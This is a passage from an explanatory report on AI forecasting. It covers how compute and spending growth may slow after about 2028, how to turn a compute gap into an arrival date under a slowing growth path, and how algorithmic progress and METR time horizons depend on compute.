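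Training runs may also keep growing for a while after hardware growth slows. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, while Nesov's 2026 system could perform a run 40 times that size. A developer with that gap could enlarge its runs by 1.6 OOMs without buying more chips, though it would have to take the capacity from experiments and paying customers.

Nesov expected data to become scarce as well. Many current models are sparse, meaning they use only a small part of their parameters for each token, and they need more training text than dense models trained with the same compute. He estimated that a very sparse model trained with 5 × 10^28 FLOP would need about 1,400 trillion tokens, equivalent to repeating 100 trillion tokens 14 times. He thought that much repetition would work poorly. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, is more optimistic,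 arguing that images, audio and video could enlarge the stock of data tenfold or more and that models can generate further training data. If Nesov is right, investors have less reason to pay for larger systems.

### What chip supply and falling margins add

A commenter on Nesov's post calculated the growth of compute from the supply of chips instead of from money:

**training compute = compute per unit of chip area × chip area produced × share of chips in the run × length of the run**

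For the following three years, the commenter expected the first three factors to grow 1.35x, 1.65x and 1.5x a year, or 3.3x combined, close to Nesov's 3.55x. Some of this growth can happen only once. AI chips used just 5 to 10% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, so output could rise quickly until AI had taken up the spare capacity. The share of chips used in one run can't keep rising either. After that, the commenter expected 1.3x a year from new factories and 1.2x from better chips, or 1.56x together. At that rate, an order of magnitude takes 5.2 years, and the second 2,000-fold increase takes 17 years instead of 22.

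The commenter suspected that profit margins explained part of the difference. Chip designers such as Nvidia keep much of what their customers pay, and if demand stopped growing they would probably have to cut prices. Nesov replied that avoidable margins make up at most about 60% of the cost of a training system. Removing them would save 2.8 of the 22 years, and only once. If prices fell before 2029, growth up to then would look even faster and the slowdown afterwards even sharper.

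Nesov did accept that spending would probably not stay flat for two decades. The largest projects of the dot-com bubble cost $19–26 billion in today's money, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies were investing three to four times as much each year. Similar growth after an AI bust would increase spending by a factor of about 1.1 a year. Combined with the 1.4x a year from cheaper compute, this makes total compute grow 1.55x a year and brings the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045. The two methods then agree, but they are not independent because Nesov made this adjustment in reply to the commenter.

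He thought a crash in the early 2030s, followed by faster growth from a lower base, was more likely than smooth growth. That path could still reach the same level by 2045, but it could take several more years to reach a compute requirement slightly above the largest training runs of 2028.

Another commenter doubted that chip efficiency would keep improving by 1.4x a year. They argued that if chip sales level off, chip designers' research budgets will too, and the efficiency gains that depend on those budgets could nearly vanish. Nesov used 1.4x because the trend had lasted for decades, and agreed that the slowdown would be deeper if the trend ended. Physical limits are a less immediate threat. Epoch AI cites a theoretical analysis that leaves room for at least a 50-fold improvement in chips, which would take nearly 12 years at 1.4x a year.

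### Why larger clusters take longer

Even a developer with enough money has to wait for construction. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that this wait would slow growth before any fixed ceiling on spending did. Investors don't know whether AI will justify billions or trillions of dollars, so they prefer to increase spending about tenfold at a time and check the returns after each increase. Larger investments have longer lead times (from planning a project to deploying the resulting model), so investors wait longer for the evidence on which they base the next increase.

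| What the developer needs | Investment | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Its own chips | $30 million–$1 billion | About 0.5 |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

The lead time grows by about four and a half years over the four orders of magnitude between $30 million and $300 billion. This fits Epoch AI's rule that each tenfold increase adds about a year.

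In 2025 OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing hardware, and Epoch AI estimated that the total was growing 2.2x a year. On that trend OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI calculated that longer lead times would delay it until around 2035.

The stated rule gives a shorter delay. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is 1.8 OOMs, which takes 5.3 years at 2.2x a year. Counting from the second half of 2025, and adding a fixed time for each OOM, gives these dates:

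| Extra time per OOM | Total delay (years) | Trillion-dollar cluster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | End of 2030 |
| 4 months | 0.6 | Mid-2031 |
| 8 months | 1.2 | Early 2032 |
| 1 year | 1.8 | About the start of 2033 |

The rows for four and eight months are included because Epoch AI, in its closing caveats, describes the extra time as perhaps "4 months instead of 8 months", although the rest of its argument uses a year. In a podcast, Sevilla and Edelman of Epoch AI discussed a version in which the first tenfold increase takes one extra year and the second takes two, which moves the cluster only to the middle of 2033. A five-year delay is about the whole lead time that the table suggests for a trillion-dollar project, so Epoch AI may have added all of that lead time instead of only the increase since 2025. A date around 2033 fits the rule as stated better.

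This slowdown is also much milder than Nesov's. One extra year per OOM reduces growth in the value of OpenAI's hardware from 2.2x to 1.8x a year. With compute per dollar improving 1.4x a year, its computing power would grow 2.5x instead of 3.1x. The argument also concerns a company's total hardware rather than its training runs. Epoch AI thought developers could keep enlarging training runs 5x a year for another year or two by giving them a bigger share of that hardware.

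The evidence since then is mixed. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about 2.1 years to build, consistent with the table. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that compute spending was growing 3x a year at OpenAI and 4x at Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Lead times had not yet slowed either company. Companies can also shorten lead times. xAI built the first Colossus cluster in 122 days, although a project of that size normally takes one to two years.

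### The ceiling in Cotra's forecast

Cotra's 2020 report already included a limit on spending. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes the passages that explain it. Cotra started from a training run costing $1 billion in 2025. The largest technology companies had $50–100 billion or more in cash and might borrow several hundred billion, so she thought one of them could spend hundreds of billions on a transformative project by 2040. Salaries, data and experiments would take part of that money, leaving about $100 billion for the final run. Growing from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years means doubling every 2.3 years, which she rounded to two.

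Cotra capped spending on a single training run at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, which she assumed would grow 3% a year. To set the cap, she looked at government megaprojects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's US GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo programme about 3.6% over its four peak years.

The year in which spending reaches the ceiling follows from these numbers. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* puts 1% of US GDP in 2021 at $233 billion, which becomes about $262 billion by 2025 at 3% a year. If *t* is the number of years after 2025, spending in billions of dollars reaches the ceiling when

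**2^(t/2) = 262 × 1.03^t**

Spending reaches the ceiling after about 17.5 years, in 2042, at roughly $440 billion for one run. Before then, spending adds 0.15 OOMs a year and cheaper compute adds 0.12, so each OOM of physical compute takes 3.7 years. Afterwards, spending adds only 0.013 OOMs a year, and each OOM takes 7.5 years. In Cotra's model, spending growth slows gradually as it nears the ceiling, so the change is less abrupt than in this calculation. Hadshar also lists a spending doubling time of 2.5 years instead of two, in which case spending would reach the ceiling in 2047.

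Cotra's slowdown comes more than a decade after Nesov's partly because they measure cost differently. Cotra counted the cost of the compute one run uses, while Nesov counted the purchase price of the whole system. A run of three and a half months uses about 7% of the working life of chips that last four years. A run on Nesov's $140 billion system would therefore cost about $10 billion, far below Cotra's ceiling. A run at her ceiling would need about $6 trillion of hardware. No single company could easily buy that much, so the purchase price limits growth first, by a little over 1 OOM.

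Epoch AI made the same distinction in its projections for 2030. The largest clusters would cost around $200 billion, nearly 1% of US GDP, but developing each model would cost only billions of dollars. Epoch AI judged that training compute could keep growing 4x to 5x a year until 2030 and reach 10^29 FLOP. It considered investment the main uncertainty.

Forecasters have previously predicted a slowdown too early. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, about several of Cotra's inputs. Many thought training costs had levelled off near $10 million. Their median forecast for the most expensive run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, which Hadshar reports was already too low in 2023. They expected spending to double only every 8.4 years after 2024 and the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years. At these rates,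 an OOM of physical compute takes about nine years. Putting their median forecasts into Cotra's model moved its median date from 2050 to about 2090, and the slower growth in spending had the largest effect.

### What investors did in 2026

By late 2026, there were signs that money was becoming harder to raise. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, sharply cut its forecasts of spending on AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models (456X Semi-AI, *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook*, 2026; EconoTimes, *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion*, 2026).

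| Year | Forecast spending | Growth over the previous year | Cut from the earlier forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $392 billion | – | Almost none |
| 2027 | $627 billion | 60% | 19% |
| 2028 | $758 billion | 21% | 28% |
| 2029 | $796 billion | 5% | 41% |
| 2030 | $923 billion | 16% | 40% |

The earlier forecast for global capital spending on AI accelerators in 2030 was $1.53 trillion, according to TMTPost's *机构：将2028年全球AI加速器资本支出预期由1.04万亿美元下调至7580亿美元，降幅高达28%*. The revision lowers the forecast average growth in spending between 2026 and 2030 from 1.4x to 1.24x a year.

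SemiAnalysis gave most weight to two causes. The leading AI companies had added recurring revenue more slowly in the third quarter of 2026, and lenders and shareholders had become more cautious about AI infrastructure. It gave less weight to delays to 5.8 gigawatts of US data-centre capacity after the midterm elections. The first two causes closely resemble the process Epoch AI described, in which investors look at the returns from one step before paying for the next.

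Compute growth should slow less than spending growth, because much of the cut to the spending forecast reflects lower prices. Eastmoney's *重磅报告突袭！GPU资本开支预测遭下调* (2026) also reports that SemiAnalysis saw prices cooling across the chip market. The forecast for 2030 spending has dropped 40%, but the forecast for total silicon area in the chips has dropped only 15%. 456X Semi-AI reports that this area is still forecast to grow 80% in 2028 and 57% in 2029.

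Dividing growth in spending by growth in area shows that a given area of silicon becomes a third cheaper in each of those years. If compute per unit of area also improves by 1.2x to 1.35x a year, the range that the commenter on Nesov's post used, the computing power of newly sold chips grows 2.2x to 2.4x in 2028 and 1.9x to 2.1x in 2029, compared with about 2.5x a year recently. In this forecast, spending nearly stops growing in 2029, but the compute it buys still roughly doubles. Part of that growth comes from falling margins, a gain that developers can't expect again in the 2030s.

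The total stock of chips also responds slowly to a fall in sales growth. Suppose sales had been growing 2.5x a year, growth suddenly dropped to 1.5x, and no chips were retired. The stock would still grow 1.9x in the first year, 1.7x in the second and 1.6x in the third.

These forecasts cover the whole market, and the largest training runs use only a small part of it. Epoch AI estimates that dedicated frontier companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had a small fraction of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and puts a frontier run at about 2.5% of installed capacity that year. With runs growing 4.5x a year and capacity 2.3x, the share nearly doubles each year and reaches 25% around the end of 2028. Few developers could go much higher while competitors and customers needed the rest, so runs may stop growing faster than total capacity at about the same time as spending stops growing.

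SemiAnalysis's forecast is only one view. 456X Semi-AI notes that analysts' consensus forecast for 2028 capital spending, made before the election, was still about $1.6 trillion. SemiAnalysis remained more optimistic than most about the revenue of the leading AI companies.

### Slowing down on purpose

Developers might also agree to grow more slowly than they could afford to. Pachocki and Kaplan published their companies' loss figures in a discussion about such pacing.

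The effect of a restriction on a forecast depends on what developers restrict. If a company postpones one training run by six months but keeps buying chips, its next run can use the larger cluster, and training compute soon returns to its earlier path. A limit on the growth rate has a lasting effect. Holding physical compute growth to 2x a year instead of 3.5x loses 0.24 OOMs each year, or 1.2 OOMs after five years, and making up that difference at 2x a year would take four more years.

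A limit based on loss would restrict effective compute, so a company with better algorithms would have to train with fewer FLOP. The forecaster would then read the date from the agreed schedule, since hardware would no longer determine how fast training runs grow. But companies could keep accumulating chips for experiments and customers, and if the agreement ended, the largest runs could quickly grow by an OOM or more.

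Pacing depends on decisions by a few companies and governments, so it works better in a forecast as a separate scenario with its own probability than as a small reduction in the growth rate.

### When growth slows and by how much

The arguments about money and construction imply different rates for physical compute once growth has slowed.

| Basis | Growth per year | OOMs per year | Years per OOM |
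|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, after the ceiling | 1.36x | 0.13 | 7.5 |
| Nesov, with flat spending | 1.4x | 0.15 | 6.8 |
| The commenter's chip-supply estimate | 1.56x | 0.19 | 5.2 |
| SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2029, converted to compute | About 2x | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| Epoch AI, one extra year per OOM | 2.5x | 0.40 | 2.5 |

The last two rows describe growth as it approaches a limit. SemiAnalysis's figure includes a fall in prices that can't continue for long, and Epoch AI's assumes that investors will pay for a trillion-dollar cluster once builders can deliver it. For the 2030s as a whole, 0.15 to 0.3 OOMs a year is more reasonable, with a central value near 0.2, or five years per OOM.

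Growth in the compute used for the largest training runs will probably start to slow between 2028 and 2031. Runs stop getting longer around 2027, and SemiAnalysis forecasts that spending on chips will slow sharply in 2028 and 2029. At about the same time, the share of world capacity going to one run approaches a practical limit. Clusters already under construction and unused capacity at the leading companies delay the slowdown, so 2030 is a sensible central estimate.

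These rates exclude algorithmic progress, which may also slow when developers have less new compute for experiments. If it slowed by the same proportion as physical compute growth does in Nesov's calculation, total growth would fall from 1 OOM a year to about 0.27.

AI revenue is the factor most likely to prevent a slowdown. Sevilla and Edelman suggested a rule of thumb that investors will put about ten times an industry's current revenue into it each year. They thought that AI companies might earn several hundred billion dollars a year by 2030, which would support trillions in investment and make even Nesov's $770 billion system affordable. After 2030, they thought, either growth would slow drastically or AI would automate enough work to pay for more chips and speed up the construction of factories and data centres. SemiAnalysis's revision reduced the forecast for new computing capacity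 to an amount that AI companies' revenue could realistically cover, which suggests that investors in 2026 were willing to invest less than the rule implies.

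## Converting one requirement when growth slows

If effective compute grows by about 1 OOM a year until 2030 and much more slowly afterwards, the OOMs in a gap no longer take equal amounts of time. A forecaster then has to add up the growth expected in each future year until the total equals the gap. If *g*(*t*) is the growth rate at time *t*, and *t*₀ is the date at which the gap has its stated size, the arrival date *T* satisfies

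**∫ g(t) dt from t₀ to T = gap**

The integral is the area under a graph of the growth rate against time. When growth is constant, this area is a rectangle, so the rule reduces to dividing the gap by the growth rate.

Most forecasters do the sum in a spreadsheet with one row per year:

1. Enter the growth in physical compute and in algorithms for each year, in OOMs, and add the two.
2. Keep a running total.
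3. Stop in the first year in which the running total reaches the gap.
4. Divide the OOMs still missing at the start of that year by the year's growth, which gives the fraction of the year that passes before arrival.

The example below assumes a gap of 5 OOMs at the start of 2027. Growth is 1 OOM a year until 2030. From then on, algorithms improve 1.3x (0.11 OOMs) a year, and hardware growth follows METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), in which compute grows 2x in 2030 and the annual growth factor falls linearly to 1.25x in 2058.

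| Year | Hardware | Algorithms | Total for the year | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | – | – | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2030 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 3.41 |
| 2031 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 3.82 |
| 2032 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 4.23 |
| 2033 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 4.62 |
| 2034 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 5.02 |

At the start of 2034, compute is 0.38 OOMs short of the requirement. It grows by 0.39 OOMs that year, so it reaches the requirement in December.

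Epoch AI's interactive model makes the same comparison with amounts instead of growth rates, and its arrival date is the first year effective compute exceeds the requirement.

### The reference path

The remaining examples all use one illustrative growth path, called the reference path, which is not a published forecast. In it, effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year from the start of 2027 to the start of 2030, and by 0.25 OOMs a year after that.

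The early rate and the change in 2030 are the central estimates from the previous two sections. METR's settings for early 2026 have compute growing 2.6x a year and software efficiency growing 5x a year, which gives a similar combined rate of 1.1 OOMs a year.

The later rate is about 1.8x a year, or roughly 0.25 OOMs. It combines growth of about 1.4x a year from hardware, the rate in *Slowdown After 2028* once funding stops growing, with about 1.3x from algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that if researchers find better algorithms mainly by running experiments, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at a fixed proportion of the growth rate of compute. When hardware growth falls from 3.55x to 1.4x a year, its rate in OOMs falls to 27% of the original. If growth from algorithms falls in the same proportion,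 today's 0.48 OOMs a year becomes 0.13, or about 1.3x.

For any gap above 3 OOMs, the reference path gives

**date = 2030 + (gap − 3) / 0.25**

| Gap at the start of 2027 | Constant growth of 1 OOM a year | Reference path | Difference (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 2029 | 2029 | 0 |
| 3 OOMs | 2030 | 2030 | 0 |
| 4 OOMs | 2031 | 2034 | 3 |
| 5 OOMs | 2032 | 2038 | 6 |
| 6 OOMs | 2033 | 2042 | 9 |
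| 8 OOMs | 2035 | 2050 | 15 |

The slowdown has no effect on a gap of 3 OOMs or less. Each OOM beyond that takes four years instead of one, so two forecasters who disagree by one OOM might give dates one year apart or four, depending on whether those dates fall before or after 2030.

Whitfill and colleagues found the same pattern when they projected METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI systems can complete with a given reliability. They used OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028. The slowdown delays AI that completes month-long tasks half the time by four years, from 2029 to 2033. It delays the more distant milestone of completing them 80% of the time by seven years, because less of the progress toward it happens during the period of fast growth. For a nearby milestone the effect can be small. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the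 projected date for AI that can take over coding moved from early 2027 to the end of 2031, and slower projected growth in compute and staff accounts for only about one year of that five-year delay.

### Why an average rate does not help

Dividing an 8-OOM gap by today's rate gives 2035, which is 15 years too early on the reference path. Averaging the early and late rates gives 0.625 OOMs a year and a date near the end of 2039, which is still ten years too early. A simple average gives equal weight to both rates, even though the fast rate lasts for three years and the slow one for twenty.

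The correct average is 8 OOMs divided by 23 years, or 0.35 OOMs a year. But to calculate it, the forecaster has to already know the wait is 23 years, which is what they are trying to find. An average over another period, such as the next decade, gives the wrong date unless the gap closes at the end of that period.

Training compute had doubled every six months since about 2010. A 2022 projection by Epoch AI assumed that growth would return, at an uncertain date, to the older trend of doubling about every 20 months. In the median projection, the largest training run uses 10^28.7 FLOP in 2030, 10^32.4 in 2040 and 10^35.3 in 2050. Epoch AI compared these amounts with the middle of Cotra's distribution, which it put at 10^34.4 FLOP without allowing for better algorithms.

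In 2030, that requirement is still 5.7 OOMs away. Growth in the 2030s covers 3.75 OOMs, and the remaining 1.9 take almost seven years at the 2040s rate of 0.28 OOMs a year. The requirement is therefore met in late 2046, close to Epoch AI's date of August 2046. If growth continued at its 2025–2030 rate, the requirement would be met in 2040.

### The start and depth of the slowdown

If fast growth lasts one year longer, until 2031, every date after that comes forward by three years:

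**(1 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 3**

The extra fast year adds 0.75 OOMs more than a slow year would, and 0.75 OOMs take three years at the later rate. A gap of 5 OOMs therefore closes in 2035 instead of 2038, and a gap of 8 OOMs in 2047 instead of 2050. A slowdown that starts a year early, in 2029, delays both dates by three years. Since the slowdown could plausibly start in either 2028 or 2031, the choice of starting year alone moves the date for a large gap by nine years.

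Small errors in the early growth rate matter for the same reason. The reference path doesn't account for training runs no longer getting longer, which Epoch AI expects to happen between 2025 and 2029 (90% confidence interval). If the growth rate falls by 0.15 OOMs a year at the start of 2028, the total in 2030 is 0.3 OOMs lower and every

later date is delayed by 1.2 years. Developers could avoid some of this delay by training on more chips at once.

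Changing the later growth rate has little effect on the dates for gaps slightly above 3 OOMs but a large effect on those for big gaps. A 5-OOM gap has 2 OOMs left in 2030, which take 13 years at 0.15 OOMs a year, so the date moves from 2038 to about 2043. The 8-OOM date moves from 2050 to 2063. A milder slowdown makes the dates earlier. With METR's assumed hardware growth, which does not fall to 1.4x a year until 2052, 5 OOMs arrive at the end of 2034 and 8 OOMs in 2043.

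Growth might also fall to zero. In Cotra's model, as *Transformative AI and Compute* explains, compute prices, spending and algorithms each follow a logistic curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off. She let the compute bought per dollar improve by 6 OOMs in total and algorithms by 1 to 5 OOMs. When every source of growth has a limit, the area under the growth curve is finite, and a gap larger than that area never closes.

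### Why a gradual slowdown changes so much

The reference path drops from 1 OOM a year to 0.25 overnight, which no real industry would do. Suppose instead that growth starts to fall in 2030 and approaches 0.25 exponentially, with a time constant of three years. This means that the part of the growth rate above 0.25 shrinks to 37% of its size every three years, or by half about every two. With *t* in years after 2030,

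**g(t) = 0.25 + 0.75 × e^(−t/3)**

The area under the second term is 0.75 × 3, so the gradual decline eventually adds 2.25 OOMs to the total. Growth at 0.25 OOMs a year would take nine years to add as much.

| Gap at the start of 2027 | Sudden drop in 2030 | Gradual decline from 2030 | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 OOMs | 2034 | early 2031 | 2.9 |
| 5 OOMs | 2038 | late 2032 | 5.3 |
| 6 OOMs | 2042 | late 2034 | 7.2 |
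| 8 OOMs | 2050 | early 2041 | 8.8 |

The gradual decline starts at the same time and ends at the same rate as the sudden drop, yet it moves the 8-OOM date almost as much as three more years of full-speed growth would. A forecaster who writes only "growth slows to 0.25 OOMs a year in 2030" leaves out whether the slowdown is sudden or gradual, which changes the date by nearly a decade.

The date for a large gap depends on how much growth exceeds the later rate in total, and much less on when the excess occurs:

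**date ≈ 2027 + (gap − total excess) / 0.25**

On the reference path, the excess is 0.75 OOMs a year for three years, or 2.25 OOMs. The gradual decline from 2030 doubles it to 4.5 OOMs. If the same decline begins in 2027, there is no period of full-speed growth, and the excess is again 2.25 OOMs. Eight OOMs then arrive in 2050, as with the sudden drop, but 3 OOMs arrive almost two years later than on the reference path. Smoothing a growth path therefore brings dates forward only if it increases the excess, so a forecaster has to decide whether 2030 marks the start or the midpoint of the decline.

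Epoch AI's interactive model contains a kind of smoothing that slightly delays dates. Spending in the model follows

**spending = limit × (1 − e^(−trend/limit))**

where the trend is what developers would spend without a limit. Spending stays below both the trend and the limit, so growth begins to slow before the two meet. The largest shortfall, compared with following the trend up to the limit and then stopping, is 37%, or 0.2 OOMs. At 0.25 OOMs a year, that moves a date back by less than ten months.

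There are good reasons to expect more growth than the reference path allows. One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* argued that AI progress lags behind compute, because developers need time to learn to carry out much larger runs and researchers keep finding improvements with the computers they already have. The commenter expected that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress would become obviously slower only around 2031 or 2032. They guessed, with low confidence, that the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve even if companies stopped adding compute and staff.

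That guess is close to the halving time in the example, but it applies only to algorithms. If hardware growth falls suddenly in 2030 while algorithmic growth declines gradually from 0.48 to 0.11 OOMs a year, the additional gain is 1.1 OOMs and the 8-OOM date is in the second half of 2045. Hardware growth may also decline gradually, since Epoch AI's argument about lead times implies that the time between investments lengthens steadily. For gaps well above 3 OOMs, the reference path is therefore more likely to give a date that is too late than too early, if fast growth lasts until 2030.

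### Errors to look for

The most common mistake is to extrapolate today's rate for decades. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* offers a rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long as it already has. Training compute has grown at roughly its present pace since 2020, so the rule supports extrapolation until the early 2030s. Constant growth is therefore a somewhat doubtful basis for a date of 2032 and a much more doubtful one for 2045.

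The opposite mistake is to apply the slow rate to the whole gap. Someone who has read that the next 3.3 OOMs of hardware growth will take 22 years may forget that this period begins after 2028. At 0.25 OOMs a year throughout, 5 OOMs take 20 years and arrive in 2047, nine years later than on the reference path. The error is the same for every gap of 3 OOMs or more, because the first 3 OOMs take twelve years instead of three.

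Physical and effective growth are easy to confuse because most published figures describe hardware or money. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* (2026) puts annual growth in the computing power of newly sold chips at 2.5x. If a forecaster uses that figure as the growth of effective compute until 2030, the total by then is 1.2 OOMs instead of 3, and a 5-OOM gap closes in 2045 instead of 2038.

A forecaster can also make this mistake in the later years only, by starting with effective growth of 1 OOM a year and then switching in 2030 to the 1.4x a year that hardware alone provides. This gives the rate of 0.15 OOMs a year and the date of 2043 for 5 OOMs, but it amounts to assuming that algorithms stop improving then.

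An outdated gap is harder to spot. A gap of 5 OOMs at the start of 2026 would have shrunk to about 4 by the start of 2027. On the reference path, 4 OOMs converts to 2034, but entering the old figure of 5 gives 2038, so a measurement that is one year out of date makes the forecast four years too late.

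## Adjusting for algorithms that depend on compute and for AI-run research

So far the forecaster has chosen a growth rate for each future year and added up the years. But nearly half of today's growth in effective compute comes from better algorithms, and the researchers who develop them need computers for their experiments and increasingly hand part of the work to AI systems. Algorithms should therefore improve more slowly if compute growth slows, which pushes distant dates back, and faster if AI systems become good researchers, which brings dates forward.

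### From compute growth to time-horizon growth

Whitfill and colleagues modelled the dependence on compute using METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI systems can complete. They start from two equations. In the first, the horizon *Y* is some function of effective compute:

**Y = F(A × C)**

Here *C* is training compute and *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms. Since effective compute is a product, its growth rate is a sum, and

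**growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)**

where *ε* is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. The other equation, a standard one in the economics of innovation, describes how algorithms improve:

**dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

*E* is the compute used for experiments, *λ* measures how much extra experiments speed up discovery, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. That rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom grow equally fast, which means *β* times the growth rate of *A* equals *λ* times the growth rate of *E*. The growth rate of *A* therefore settles at *λ/β* times that of experiment compute.

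If training and experiments also take fixed shares of a developer's total research compute *R*, then *C*, *E* and *R* all grow at the same rate, and

**growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R**

Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates. In this equation, that is possible only if *ε* was constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

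Whitfill and colleagues estimate *ε* at about 0.454 and take a *λ/β* of about 0.95 from earlier work on OpenAI. With these values, the horizon grows about 0.89 times as fast as compute when both are measured in OOMs a year.

| Growth of research compute | Growth of the horizon | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 4x a year | 3.4x a year | 7 months |
| 2x a year | 1.8x a year | 14 months |
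| 1.4x a year | 1.3x a year | 28 months |

The top row matches the seven-month doubling time that METR had measured up to 2025.

### A check on two families of models

If *ε* is constant, models with the same algorithms should lie on a straight line when horizon is plotted against training compute on logarithmic axes. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 each come in several sizes trained in nearly the same way. Whitfill and colleagues collected 30 data points from the two families, covering about 4 OOMs of compute. They measured the Llama horizons directly, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the rest from benchmark scores.

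A single slope for all the data gave an R² of 0.906, so it explained about 91% of the variation left after each combination of model family and benchmark was given its own starting level. The points level off slightly at the top, possibly because Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same text, which gave the larger models less data per parameter. That ratio probably stayed closer to constant among the models METR measured. When the researchers replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss, R² rose to 0.949.

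This supports a constant *ε*, although the researchers don't consider two model families decisive. It provides no evidence about *λ/β*, because the models within each family use the same algorithms. The claim that algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth is based on the innovation equation.

The same model estimates algorithmic progress at about 3.5x a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9x to 37x. This is the growth in effective compute that the horizon implies, after subtracting compute growth. The central value is close to the 3x a year measured from language-model loss, and the estimate also includes improvements made after pretraining.

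### The forecast under OpenAI's spending plans

To project dates, Whitfill and colleagues multiplied projected compute growth by the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth. They reconstructed OpenAI's research compute since 2018 from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then used OpenAI's spending forecasts up to 2030. After 2030, they held growth at its 2029–2030 rate. They assumed throughout that compute per dollar would keep improving as it had.

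On this path, one-month tasks are delayed by four years at 50% reliability (from 2029 to 2033) and by seven years at 80%, while one-week tasks at 50% reliability are delayed by only two years.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the growth they require happens after it begins. Suppose horizon growth fell to a third of its former rate at the start of 2028. A milestone that the old trend put at the start of 2029 would then take three years instead of one, a delay of two years. A milestone due at the start of 2031 would take nine years instead of three, a delay of six.

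Diminishing returns make the delays longer. Allowing *ε* to fall as compute rises fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, and increases the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven. Each further improvement then needs more compute than the last, so a larger share of the required compute must come from the slow period.

Human researchers make little difference. If algorithms depend on labour *L* as well as experiment compute,

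**growth of A = (λ/β) × [(1 − α) × growth of E + α × growth of L]**

where *α* is the weight on labour, which Whitfill and colleagues put at about 0.67 for OpenAI. Its staff had been growing 1.6x a year. If that continued while compute growth halved, horizon growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. A company that can't afford more chips would probably hire more slowly too, which brings the figure back towards 50%.

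In the central model, compute is the only input to better algorithms, so automated labour cannot speed up their development. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms ever faster without more computers. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is contestable and that their forecast applies only until such a process begins.

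### Faster growth in 2026

Later measurements of the horizon are well above the seven-month trend. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, puts growth at about 10x a year, compared with about 3x before 2024. It attributes this to the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a sizeable share of compute and can no longer expand faster than the total. In April's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5.

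*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the longer and more open-ended tasks that METR added to its tests in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that growth was still exponential on tasks that a computer can check, but that the models were weaker at work that needs judgement. AI systems also designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful.

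Six doublings take three and a half years at seven months each but two years at four months each. At the faster pace, a milestone six doublings away at the end of 2025 would arrive before the slowdown in 2028, so the slowdown would not delay it. The proportional rule could still hold for growth after 2028, but a forecaster who applies it with the 2019–2025 ratio would start from too low a horizon.

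### How long progress lags behind compute

Algorithmic progress also takes time to respond to a slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues ignore this delay because algorithmic progress completes half of any adjustment within months when compute is growing quickly. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expects a longer lag. In his comment on *Slowdown After 2028*, he guessed that the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve if companies stopped adding compute and staff. He argued that companies can learn to make better use of their existing staff and chips when they stop expanding so fast.

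The size of *λ* accounts for much of this disagreement. If experiment compute stops growing, the innovation equation implies that

**years for algorithmic progress to halve = 1 / (λ × ln m)**

where *m* is the annual growth factor before the stop. At 4x a year and *λ* = 1, the rate halves in about nine months. A halving time of two to three years needs a *λ* of about 0.24 to 0.36, which means that doubling experiment compute speeds up discovery by only 18% to 28%.

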